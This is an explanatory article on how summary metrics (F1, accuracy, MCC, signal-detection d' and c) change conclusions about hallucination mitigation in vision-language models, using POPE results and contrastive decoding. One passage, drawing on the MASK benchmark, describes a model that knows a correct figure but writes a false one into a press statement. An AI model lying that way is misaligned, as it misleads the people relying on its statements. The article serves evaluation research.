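# How the Choice of Summary Metric Changes Conclusions About Hallucination Mitigation

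## Hallucination benchmarks and the numbers they report

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their input. Vision-language models, which take in an image and text and reply in text, also hallucinate. For example, they may describe a bench in a photograph that doesn't contain one. Many research groups have proposed mitigation methods, which change a model's training, prompts or decoding (the procedure that picks each next word) to make it hallucinate less.

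Developers usually test a hallucination mitigation method by running the model with and without it on a benchmark, a set of test items with reference answers. They then condense thousands of graded answers into a summary metric, a single number such as accuracy, F1 or a hallucination rate. These metrics penalise false claims, omissions and refusals differently, so the same answers can look better on one metric and worse on another.

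### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use "hallucination" to mean "confident, plausible falsehoods". This is close to everyday usage, but researchers have judged falsehood against different references. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. The term later came to include factual errors too.

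If a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and is then asked where Holmes lives, it may reply that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation specify its reference world (a document, a database, an image) and a rule for conflicts between sources. An output then hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false under that reference and rule. A claim that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the reference is labelled "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, although it would under the older summarisation definition. They argue that it is unclear what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced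 unless the reference is known.

Faithfulness is agreement with the input, and factuality is agreement with the world. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind of error. A model that describes apples in a picture as peaches is unfaithful, and one that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids makes a factual error. An answer can have one property without the other. For example, if a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a model asked where the Games took place according to the document answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful.

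*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and, after the Paris Games, it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is wrong but not a hallucination. This definition is hard to apply without access to the training data, which differ from model to model, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. The distinction matters in practice because declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge.

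In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A model that plainly states a mistaken belief is therefore inaccurate but honest, while one that knows the right figure and writes a wrong one into a press statement is dishonest even though its belief is accurate. This makes a high score on a test of factual recall weak evidence of honesty, though Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present such scores as evidence of it.

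### Three kinds of test

One format lets the model write freely and then checks the text for unsupported content. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) to do this for image captions. It relies on COCO, a large collection of photographs in which human annotators have outlined every object from 80 classes and written captions of their own. A program picks out the words in a model's caption that name one of those classes, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. Any object that appears neither in the outlines nor in the human captions is a hallucination. There are two versions of the score:

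CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

One model in Rohrbach and colleagues' study captioned a photograph of a woman on a cell phone and added that she was sitting on a bench, which was not in the picture. One of the three objects in the caption was therefore hallucinated, giving a CHAIRi of 0.33 and a CHAIRs of 1. A second model left the bench out and scored 0 on both. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 compared with 0.54 for the correct caption. CHAIR does not penalize a caption for leaving objects out, so a caption that names a single correct object gets a perfect score. Rohrbach and colleagues remark that captions are summaries and need not name everything, which is reasonable for captions.

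The second format is a yes/no question. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, moved to it because CHAIR scores depended on the wording of the prompt. When they asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRi went from 10.5% to 18.8%. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), takes 500 COCO images and puts six questions about each, of the form "Is there a car in the image?". Three of the six concern objects that are present and three concern objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

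- In the random version, the program draws them at random from the objects the image lacks.
- In the popular version, it takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset and missing from this image.
- In the adversarial version, it takes missing objects that most often occur alongside the ones in the image, such as a keyboard where there is a laptop.

Each version has 1,500 questions whose true answer is "yes" and 1,500 whose true answer is "no". Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the "yes" questions are the same in all three versions, so only the absent objects make one version harder than another.

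Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combined both formats on 1,004 images. In the free-text part the model describes the image. Its description gets a CHAIR score and a second score, Cover:

Cover = annotated objects that the description mentions / all annotated objects

AMBER's Cover score measures object recall, which CHAIR does not. Hal is the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed beforehand as likely inventions for that image. When Wang and colleagues cut the descriptions off at different lengths, longer descriptions tended to have higher Cover and Hal scores. The yes/no part has 14,216 questions, more than half of them about attributes such as colour, number or action. The overall AMBER Score is the average of (1 − CHAIR) and the F1 from the yes/no part, and does not include Cover.

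In the third format, the model answers short factual questions and may decline. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, is the usual example. Each answer is correct, wrong or an abstention, where the model declines or says it does not know. Bang and colleagues include a variant with questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, where declining is the only good response.

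"Hallucination rate" on such a test means wrong answers as a share of some total, and the total varies. If a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines the other 40, its hallucination rate is 15% of all questions, or 25% of the questions it answered. CHAIRi and CHAIRs are also hallucination rates, with objects and captions as their respective totals.

### The outcome table and its metrics

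On a yes/no test every answer falls into one of four cells. Here is a tiny example with ten questions, five about objects that are present and five about objects that are absent:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | True positive (TP): 4 | False negative (FN): 1 |
| Object absent | False positive (FP): 2 | True negative (TN): 3 |

The two false positives are the hallucinations, and the false negative is an omission. All the usual metrics are calculated from these four counts. The formulas below follow Chicco and Jurman (2020), *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, except for the yes ratio, which Li and colleagues report for POPE.

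| Metric | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) / all | 70% |
| Precision: share of "yes" answers that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% |
| Recall: share of present objects that the model affirms | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 72.7% |
| False-yes rate: share of absent objects that the model affirms | FP / (FP + TN) | 40% |
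| Yes ratio: share of all questions answered "yes" | (TP + FP) / all | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of the accuracies on present and absent objects | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 70% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.41 |

MCC is the correlation between the true answers and the model's answers. It runs from −1 (every answer wrong) to +1 (every answer right), and a coin toss gets 0 on average.

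F1 has two peculiarities that matter for hallucination. True negatives do not appear in its formula, so a correct "no" about an absent object earns nothing directly. F1 also changes when "yes" and "no" swap roles. If one counts "no" as the positive class in the example, the same ten answers give an F1 of 66.7% instead of 72.7%, while accuracy and MCC stay where they were. This is a live issue, because AMBER computes precision and recall for questions whose true answer is "no", whereas POPE treats "yes" as positive. An F1 from one is not comparable with an F1 from the other. (The POPE paper's own description of precision and recall is loose, but the numbers in its tables fit the standard formulas.)

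A model that answers "yes" to everything, without looking at the image, gets an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7% on any test where half the true answers are "yes". Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular version of POPE and got exactly those scores. The same arithmetic weakens one of their arguments for POPE, which is that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main runs, and a model that does this will have an F1 close to the always-yes value. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that POPE is stable for models that do discriminate between "yes" and "no" cases.

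### Mitigation methods and the headline number

For vision-language models, *Beyond Logits* (2026) sorts mitigation methods into contrastive decoding, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and direct intervention on attention or visual features. Contrastive decoding computes the scores for the next word twice, once normally and once under a condition that encourages hallucination, such as a distorted image, and uses the difference. *CONCOR* (2026) gives the general form:

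z_CD = (1 + α)·z − α·z⁻

Here z is the normal scores, z⁻ is the scores under the degraded condition, and α is the strength of the correction. The correction makes the model less likely to choose words it would favour even without a clear view of the image. Researchers dispute whether this reduces hallucination. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) attributes the benchmark gains to a change in decoding behaviour.

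Attention and hidden-state methods alter the network's internal values as it generates text. One method in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) lowers the weight of image tokens whose share of attention does not match their visual prominence. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes others that shift the model's internal values in a direction extracted from contrasting inputs. Preference training, a kind of fine-tuning, uses pairs of better and worse answers to train the model to favour the better one. Training to abstain rewards the model for answering "I don't know" when it is uncertain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), the size of that reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

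Papers on these methods emphasize different metrics, even for the same benchmark. Li and colleagues chose F1 as the major metric for POPE and reported the yes ratio for reference. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) also reports F1 for POPE, while *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy and interprets higher accuracy as fewer hallucinations. The *POPE* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a package that runs benchmarks, lists accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and yes ratio, and names F1 as the primary metric for aggregation.

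Metrics disagree on real models, and the ten-question example shows how this can happen. Suppose a mitigation method changes two of the model's "no" answers to "yes", one about a present object and one about an absent object. F1 rises from 72.7% to 76.9%, and MCC from 0.41 to 0.50. Accuracy and balanced accuracy stay at 70%. The false-yes rate, which measures hallucination, rises from 40% to 60%. A paper would therefore report an improvement if it led with F1, but worse hallucination if it led with the false-yes rate.

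## Why accuracy and F1 rank the same answers differently

Published results contain the same kind of split as the ten-question example above. In a paper about errors in POPE's reference labels, Neuhaus and Hein ran 17 open-weight vision-language models on the benchmark and reported each model's full counts under the original labels. The table shows two of those models, InternVL2.5-26B and PaliGemma2-10B, on the adversarial version.

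| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-10B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,402 | 1,177 |
| False positives (hallucinations) | 361 | 77 |
| True negatives | 1,139 | 1,423 |
| False negatives (omissions) | 98 | 323 |
| Recall | **93.5%** | 78.5% |
| F1 | **85.9%** | 85.5% |
| Precision | 79.5% | **93.9%** |
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 84.7% | **86.7%** |
| False-yes rate | 24.1% | **5.1%** |
| MCC | 0.70 | **0.74** |
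| F1 with "no" as the positive class | 83.2% | **87.7%** |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal because half the objects are present. InternVL2.5-26B leads on recall and F1, and PaliGemma2-10B leads on everything else. The F1 ranking also depends on which answer counts as positive. AMBER treats "no" as the positive class, and under that convention PaliGemma2-10B leads on F1 by more than four points.

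The F1 gap of less than half a point could easily be due to chance on 3,000 questions, but the 19-point gap in false-yes rate could not. Among the 17 models, InternVL2.5-26B ranks 9th by F1, 13th by accuracy and 15th by false-yes rate (counting the lowest rate as first). PaliGemma2-10B ranks 13th by F1, 6th by accuracy and 2nd by false-yes rate.

Averaged over the three versions of POPE, InternVL2.5-26B has the highest F1 of all 17 models, 90.1%, but also the third-highest false-yes rate, 14.4%. Ovis2-8B's F1 is only 0.1 points lower, and its false-yes rate is 5.1%. A reader who sees only the F1 scores would think the two models perform about equally well.

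### When one more "yes" raises F1

The formula for F1 is easier to interpret after a small rearrangement. TP + FP is the number of "yes" answers, and TP + FN is the number of objects really present, so

F1 = 2TP / ("yes" answers + present objects)

Call the denominator D. Now suppose the model changes one "no" to a "yes", and the object has probability p of being present. D grows by 1 whatever the truth is, and TP grows by p on average. The expected new F1 is 2(TP + p) / (D + 1), which is larger than 2TP / D exactly when

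p > TP / D = F1 / 2

Changing an answer from "no" to "yes" raises accuracy on average when p, the probability that "yes" is correct, is above 1/2, because the change gains a correct answer with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. The same change raises F1 on average when p is above half the current F1 score. When p is between F1/2 and 1/2, the change therefore raises F1 and lowers accuracy.

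PaliGemma2-10B has an F1 of 85.5%, so additional "yes" answers would raise its F1 but lower its accuracy if between 42.7% and 50% of them were correct. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" 509 more times than PaliGemma2-10B (1,763 against 1,254), with 225 more true positives and 284 more false positives, so 44.2% of the additional "yes" answers were correct. (These are net differences between two models, not 509 identifiable questions, but the same algebra applies.) InternVL2.5-26B therefore has 59 fewer correct answers overall but a higher F1.

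The rule seems to go back to *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues, 2013). The proof starts with any set of items that a classifier labels positive and computes half of the resulting F1. It then shows that labelling positive exactly those items whose probability exceeds that half never lowers F1. The best policy is therefore a cut-off on probability, and only one cut-off equals half of the F1 it produces. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this cut-off is never above 0.5. The paper also shows that the best cut-off for balanced accuracy is the share of positives in the test, which is again one half on POPE.

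Later writers tend to credit Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, as does *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023), which rederives the rule in a few lines of calculus. Lipton and colleagues themselves cite the 2013 paper for a similar result. What they added is a shorter proof and a version for scores that are not probabilities. In that version, answering "yes" pays when the odds that the item is positive exceed

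TP / (TP + FP + FN)

In ordinary cost-sensitive decisions, the cut-off depends only on how bad each kind of error is. With F1, it depends on how well the model already does. At PaliGemma2-10B's F1 score, a developer who tunes for F1 in effect treats a hallucination as three quarters as bad as an omission. At an F1 of 66.7%, a hallucination counts only half as much. Tuning for F1 is therefore most lenient about hallucination in the weakest models, which is odd for a hallucination benchmark.

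Under F1, the value of a "yes" also depends on the other questions in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If it is more likely to be positive than any other item in its batch, the best F1 requires a "yes". If the batch is large and every other item has a 50% chance, the best achievable F1 is close to 2/3, and a "yes" improves F1 only for items with a chance above 33%, so the same item should get a "no".

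### The always-yes baseline

A model that cannot tell present objects from absent ones might answer "yes" at random to a share q of the questions. On a balanced test, its expected F1 is then q / (q + ½), which is 16.7% if it says "yes" to a tenth of the questions, 50% if it says "yes" to half, and 66.7% if it says "yes" to all of them. Its expected accuracy is 50% in each case. A model that always answers "no" also has 50% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.

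Lipton and colleagues prove in general that, without information about individual items, a classifier maximises expected F1 by calling everything positive, however rare positives are. They encountered this problem when assigning subject headings to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. They chose a cut-off for each heading to maximise F1 averaged over headings. For some rare headings the classifier had learned nothing useful, and the procedure assigned several of these, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

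Unlike F1, MCC does not reward always answering "yes". On POPE, this strategy gets an F1 of 66.7%, but a balanced accuracy of 50% and an MCC of 0. The MCC formula gives 0/0 for a constant answer, so Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and show that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

Always answering yes gives an F1 of about 67% on POPE, so that is the scale's effective starting point. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 78.5% on the adversarial version, only about a third of the way from the always-yes score to a perfect one. Its accuracy of 74.4% is about half the way from 50% to 100%.

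Printing the baseline next to the results makes such scores easier to judge. *M-ArtAgent* (Liu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different task, deciding whether one artist influenced another, on 2,000 pairs of which half were positive. One comparison system, a language model with a plain prompt, had an F1 of 71.0%, only four points above always answering "yes". A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered F1 to 69.6%, but it also raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and for "no", from 61.8% to 64.2%. It cut the false-yes rate from 60% to 50%, which F1 alone would not have shown. Both F1 differences are about as large as the variation between test folds, so neither prompt is clearly better.

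### Separating sensitivity from the decision threshold

Two models can differ in how well they distinguish present from absent objects and in how much evidence it takes for them to output "yes". Accuracy and F1 each combine these two properties in a single score. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, can separate them.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains the idea for people looking for prohibited items, or targets, in luggage. Each image gives the inspector some amount of evidence that a target is there. The evidence is noisy, so images with a target and images without one each produce a spread of values. The values are higher on average when there is a target, but the two distributions overlap. The inspector sets a decision threshold, also called the criterion, and says "yes" when the evidence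 exceeds it. With a lower threshold, the inspector catches more targets but also raises more false alarms.

If both distributions are normal and equally wide, recall and the false-yes rate are enough to recover both quantities:

d' = z(recall) − z(false-yes rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-yes rate)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the distributions in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres, so 0 is neutral and a negative value means a tendency to say "yes".

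| | z(recall) | z(false-yes rate) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1.51 | −0.70 | 2.22 | −0.40 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.79 | −1.63 | 2.42 | +0.42 |

On these figures, PaliGemma2-10B is slightly more sensitive, and the two models' thresholds are almost equally far from neutral on opposite sides. Suppose two models both have a d' of 2.42, but one has a threshold 0.4 below neutral and the other 0.4 above. Both have an accuracy of 86.9%, but the first has an F1 of 87.8% and the second 85.8%, so greater readiness to say "yes" raises F1 by two points. This difference is enough to hide PaliGemma2-10B's advantage in sensitivity. If both real models used a neutral threshold, the theory predicts that F1 and accuracy would both be about 88.7% for PaliGemma2-10B and 86.6% for InternVL2.5-26B, so both metrics would rank PaliGemma2-10B higher.

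The incentive to answer yes is larger for weaker models. At a d' of 1, a model with a neutral threshold says yes to 31% of absent objects and has an F1 of 69.1%. With the threshold that maximises F1, it says yes to 53% of them, and its F1 rises to 71.9%.

Vision-language researchers have begun to report d' and c. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses them for questions about whether two photographs show the same individual animal. On its rough scale, a d' of 0.5 is weak, 1 is moderate, 2 is strong and 3 is near the ceiling, which corresponds to balanced accuracies of 60%, 69%, 84% and 93%. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, the benchmark adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates. With that correction, always answering "yes" on POPE gives a d' of exactly 0 and a c of about −3.4, which correctly describes a model with no discrimination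 and an extreme yes-bias.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model can hallucinate either because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because its threshold for making a claim is too low. This distinction matters for mitigation because raising the threshold reduces false claims but leaves the model no better at telling what is in the picture.

### Does the theory fit language models?

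Signal detection theory was not designed for language models. Its usefulness for them depends on the testable assumption that changing only a model's tendency to answer "yes" changes the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d').

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested this with models that judged whether texts were AI-written. Each prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. Only 14 comparisons are informative, because in the rest the models gave near-constant answers in at least one condition. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14, and d' in 3, by 0.10 on average. This is good support, though it comes from few usable comparisons. It also means that c depends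 on both the model and the prompt, so a threshold measured with one wording of the POPE question may not hold for another.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested the hypothesis that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes only the threshold. Temperature changed sensitivity as well. The paper's explanation is that the model may generate a different answer at another temperature, so it is no longer judging the same answer. Many mitigation methods also intervene in decoding, so it would be unsafe to assume that they change only the threshold, and researchers need to measure both.

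### Unequal variances and ROC curves

The formulas for d' and c assume that the evidence is equally spread out for present and absent objects. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that data from human subjects often violate this assumption, and gives an alternative measure that does not need it:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(recall) − s·z(false-yes rate)]

Here s is the spread for absent objects divided by the spread for present ones. When s = 1, d_a equals d'.

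A moderate violation of this assumption would be enough to erase or reverse PaliGemma2-10B's lead in sensitivity on POPE. If s is 0.78 for both models, meaning that the evidence for present objects is about 28% more spread out than the evidence for absent ones, both have a d_a of 2.30. If s is lower than that for both, InternVL2.5-26B has the higher d_a. We can tell from the counts that the two models have very different thresholds, but not which one discriminates better.

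Settling that requires a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-yes rate at every threshold. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* describes how to draw it. Each threshold gives one point, and the line through the points runs from (0, 0), where the model always answers "no", to (1, 1), where it always answers "yes". Guessing gives the diagonal between those two points. If one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is better at any threshold. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how many false claims the user will tolerate.

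POPE's published counts give one point on the ROC curve per model. Getting more points requires graded answers. For an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probability of the word "yes" and vary the cut-off. Otherwise, the model can rate its confidence, as human subjects do. A yes/no answer with three levels of confidence gives six response categories and therefore five points. Researchers can also use these points to check the equal-variance assumption. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* did this for individual listeners by calculating d' at each confidence level. If the variances are equal, the values should be similar at every level. They were for one of the paper's two example listeners, but not for the other.

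In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had the same true sensitivity but different thresholds. A sound measure should report a significant difference in only 5% of such experiments. The common measures, including d′, exceeded that rate under most circumstances, as did a non-parametric estimate of the area under the ROC curve. Only d_a performed well in almost all cases. One of the measures that failed was recall minus the false-yes rate. Balanced accuracy is half that quantity plus ½, so it is not a safe way to remove yes-bias from a comparison, although always answering yes does not inflate it. The simulations modelled human memory, and it is not known whether evidence inside vision-language models has similar distributions.

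### The case for F1 and the case against it

Chicco and Jurman trace F1 to Dice and Sørensen, who independently proposed it for ecology in the 1940s, and to its rediscovery in information retrieval in the 1970s. F1 ignores true negatives, which in retrieval are all the irrelevant documents that a search engine correctly leaves out, and there may be billions of them. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) lists other fields where ignoring true negatives can be appropriate, such as fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate transactions might be huge.

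The argument also applies to some hallucination tests. If one added 10,000 easy questions to POPE, such as whether a kitchen photo shows a submarine, and both models answered all of them correctly, both accuracies would rise to about 97% and both false-yes rates would fall below 4%, but F1 would not change. Free-text captions are similar because there is no sensible way to count everything a caption correctly leaves out.

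F1 also has a technical defence. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) looks for the F-score whose ranking best reconciles the rankings by precision and recall. That score is F1 if the share of true negatives is fixed and all performances consistent with it are equally likely. But according to the paper's subtitle, the best score is "rarely F1".

Critics of F1 object mostly to its focus on one class. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists this among seven flaws, along with the fact that true negatives can change arbitrarily without affecting the score, and that F1 averages badly across classes or runs. It concedes that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone who cares about only one class. Lipton and colleagues add that F1's asymmetry is a problem when both kinds of error are serious, as in classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

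For POPE, the critics of F1 have the better argument. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects, and in the adversarial version they chose the ones most likely to draw a false "yes", so these objects are not an endless supply of easy negatives. A hallucination benchmark exists to test whether a model correctly answers "no" to such questions, but F1 gives no direct credit for those answers.

Some users will still prefer the model with the higher F1. Someone who searches a photo archive for every picture of a bicycle can discard a false hit in a second but may never find out about a missed one. InternVL2.5-26B misses 225 fewer objects than PaliGemma2-10B (98 versus 323) but hallucinates 284 more, so it is the better choice when an omission is more than 284/225, or about 1.26, times as bad as a hallucination.

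## How a shift towards "yes" can pass for less hallucination

On the random version of POPE, half of the objects asked about are present, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" to only about 39% of the questions. A method that only made it answer "yes" more often would raise its accuracy if more than half of the extra "yes" answers were correct, even though the rest would be new hallucinations. Critics argue that such a shift explains much of the apparent success of contrastive decoding.

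### How contrastive decoding works

The best-known version is Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. For every word it generates, VCD goes through these steps:

1. In the normal pass, the model reads the image, the question and the text so far, and gives every possible next word a score.
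2. In the corrupted pass, the model does the same with random noise added to the image.
3. VCD combines the two sets of scores. With the usual strength α of 1, it doubles the normal scores and subtracts the corrupted ones.
4. A plausibility constraint discards every word whose probability in the normal pass is below a fraction β of the top word's probability. The usual β is 0.1.
5. The model picks a word from those that remain. It can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities, or use greedy decoding, which always takes the top word.

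The method assumes that a model given an unclear image falls back on what is typical. Leng and colleagues use the example of a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less probable and the model favours "yellow" or "green". Subtracting the corrupted scores should therefore penalise "yellow". The constraint is needed because the corrupted scores also reflect sound grammar and common sense, and subtracting those could promote absurd words.

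Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) change only the corrupted pass. ICD keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction, such as one saying that the model is a "confused objects detector". According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), such an instruction brings out hallucinations that the subtraction can remove. SID changes neither input, but after the early layers it keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention.

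On a yes/no question, what matters is the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Contrastive decoding changes it as follows:

new margin = normal margin + α × (normal margin − corrupted margin)

Suppose the normal margin is −0.5, a weak "no", and the noise lowers it to −2. With α = 1 the new margin is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1, so the answer becomes "yes". The calculation is the same whether or not the object is in the picture. So if the corruption generally makes a model lean towards "no", the contrast will generally make it lean towards "yes".

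### Recovering the error rates

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the random POPE questions with a clean image but only 28.2% with a noised one. They attribute this to noise hiding objects. In one of their examples, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits. As noise increased, it counted three, two and then none, so the noise did not exaggerate the error, and VCD still answered four.

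Yin and colleagues published accuracy and yes ratios, but not false-yes rates. On a test where half the objects are present, the first two determine the third. Accuracy is the average of recall and (1 − false-yes rate), and the yes ratio is the average of recall and the false-yes rate. Adding and subtracting these gives

recall = accuracy + yes ratio − 0.5

false-yes rate = yes ratio − accuracy + 0.5

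The accuracy and yes ratio in the table are Yin and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on COCO images. The other columns are calculated from those rounded figures.

| | Accuracy | Yes ratio | Recall | False-yes rate | F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | | | | | | |
| No mitigation | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 85.5% | 2.75 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 88.2% | 2.46 |
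| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 86.9% | 2.55 |
| "Yes" prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 86.3% | 2.71 |
| Forced "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 89.0% | 2.67 |
| **Adversarial** | | | | | | |
| No mitigation | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% | 82.3% | 2.05 |
| VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 82.4% | 1.84 |
| SID | 82.3% | 47.9% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 81.9% | 1.86 |
| "Yes" prompt | 83.7% | 44.0% | 77.7% | 10.3% | 82.7% | 2.03 |
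| Forced "yes" | 83.6% | 50.1% | 83.7% | 16.5% | 83.6% | 1.96 |

On the random version, VCD improves accuracy by 1.5 points and F1 by almost 3, but the false-yes rate more than triples, with hallucinations rising from roughly 30 to roughly 120 of the 1,500 absent objects. On the adversarial version, the false-yes rate more than doubles and accuracy falls, but F1 barely changes. Someone reading only the F1 scores would conclude that VCD helps on the easy random questions and does no harm on the hard adversarial ones.

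The recall column is a check on the arithmetic. Each method has about the same recall in both versions, as it should, because both use the same questions about present objects.

The original VCD results show the same pattern. On the adversarial version, Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9% and its F1 from 77.6% to 81.3%. Precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%, which, together with their recall figures, implies that the false-yes rate rose from 14.8% to 21.5%. They noted that the F1 gain for this model came mainly from recall, but described the overall result as a reduction in object hallucination.

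A shift towards "yes" improves accuracy only if more than half of the additional "yes" answers are correct. Yin and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to the yes ratio moving closer to 50%, but their own results don't quite fit that explanation. On the adversarial version, SID moved the yes ratio from 42.6% to 47.9%, yet accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For VCD, about 60% of the additional "yes" answers are correct on the random version and about 42% on the adversarial version. Additional "yes" answers raise F1 when the share that are correct is more than half the F1 score. The adversarial figure is just above that threshold, so F1 holds steady while accuracy drops.

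VCD's results are also most favorable on COCO, one of POPE's three image sources. VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points on all six test sets that use images from the other two, A-OKVQA and GQA.

Many papers report accuracy and F1 but no yes ratio. A reader can recover it on a balanced test:

yes ratio = (½ + ½ F1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

For instance, Yin and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.8% and an F1 of 79.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial A-OKVQA questions. From these, the formula gives a yes ratio of 55%, close to the 54.9% they published.

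### Sham methods

The last two rows for each version in the table show sham methods, which Yin and colleagues designed to change the answers without addressing hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close.

On the random version, forcing "yes" raised accuracy by 2.5 points, more than VCD did, while the prompt raised it by only 0.5 points on this model. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, both shams beat VCD. The prompt raised accuracy by 3.5 points and forcing "yes" raised it by 3.3, compared with 2.5 for VCD.

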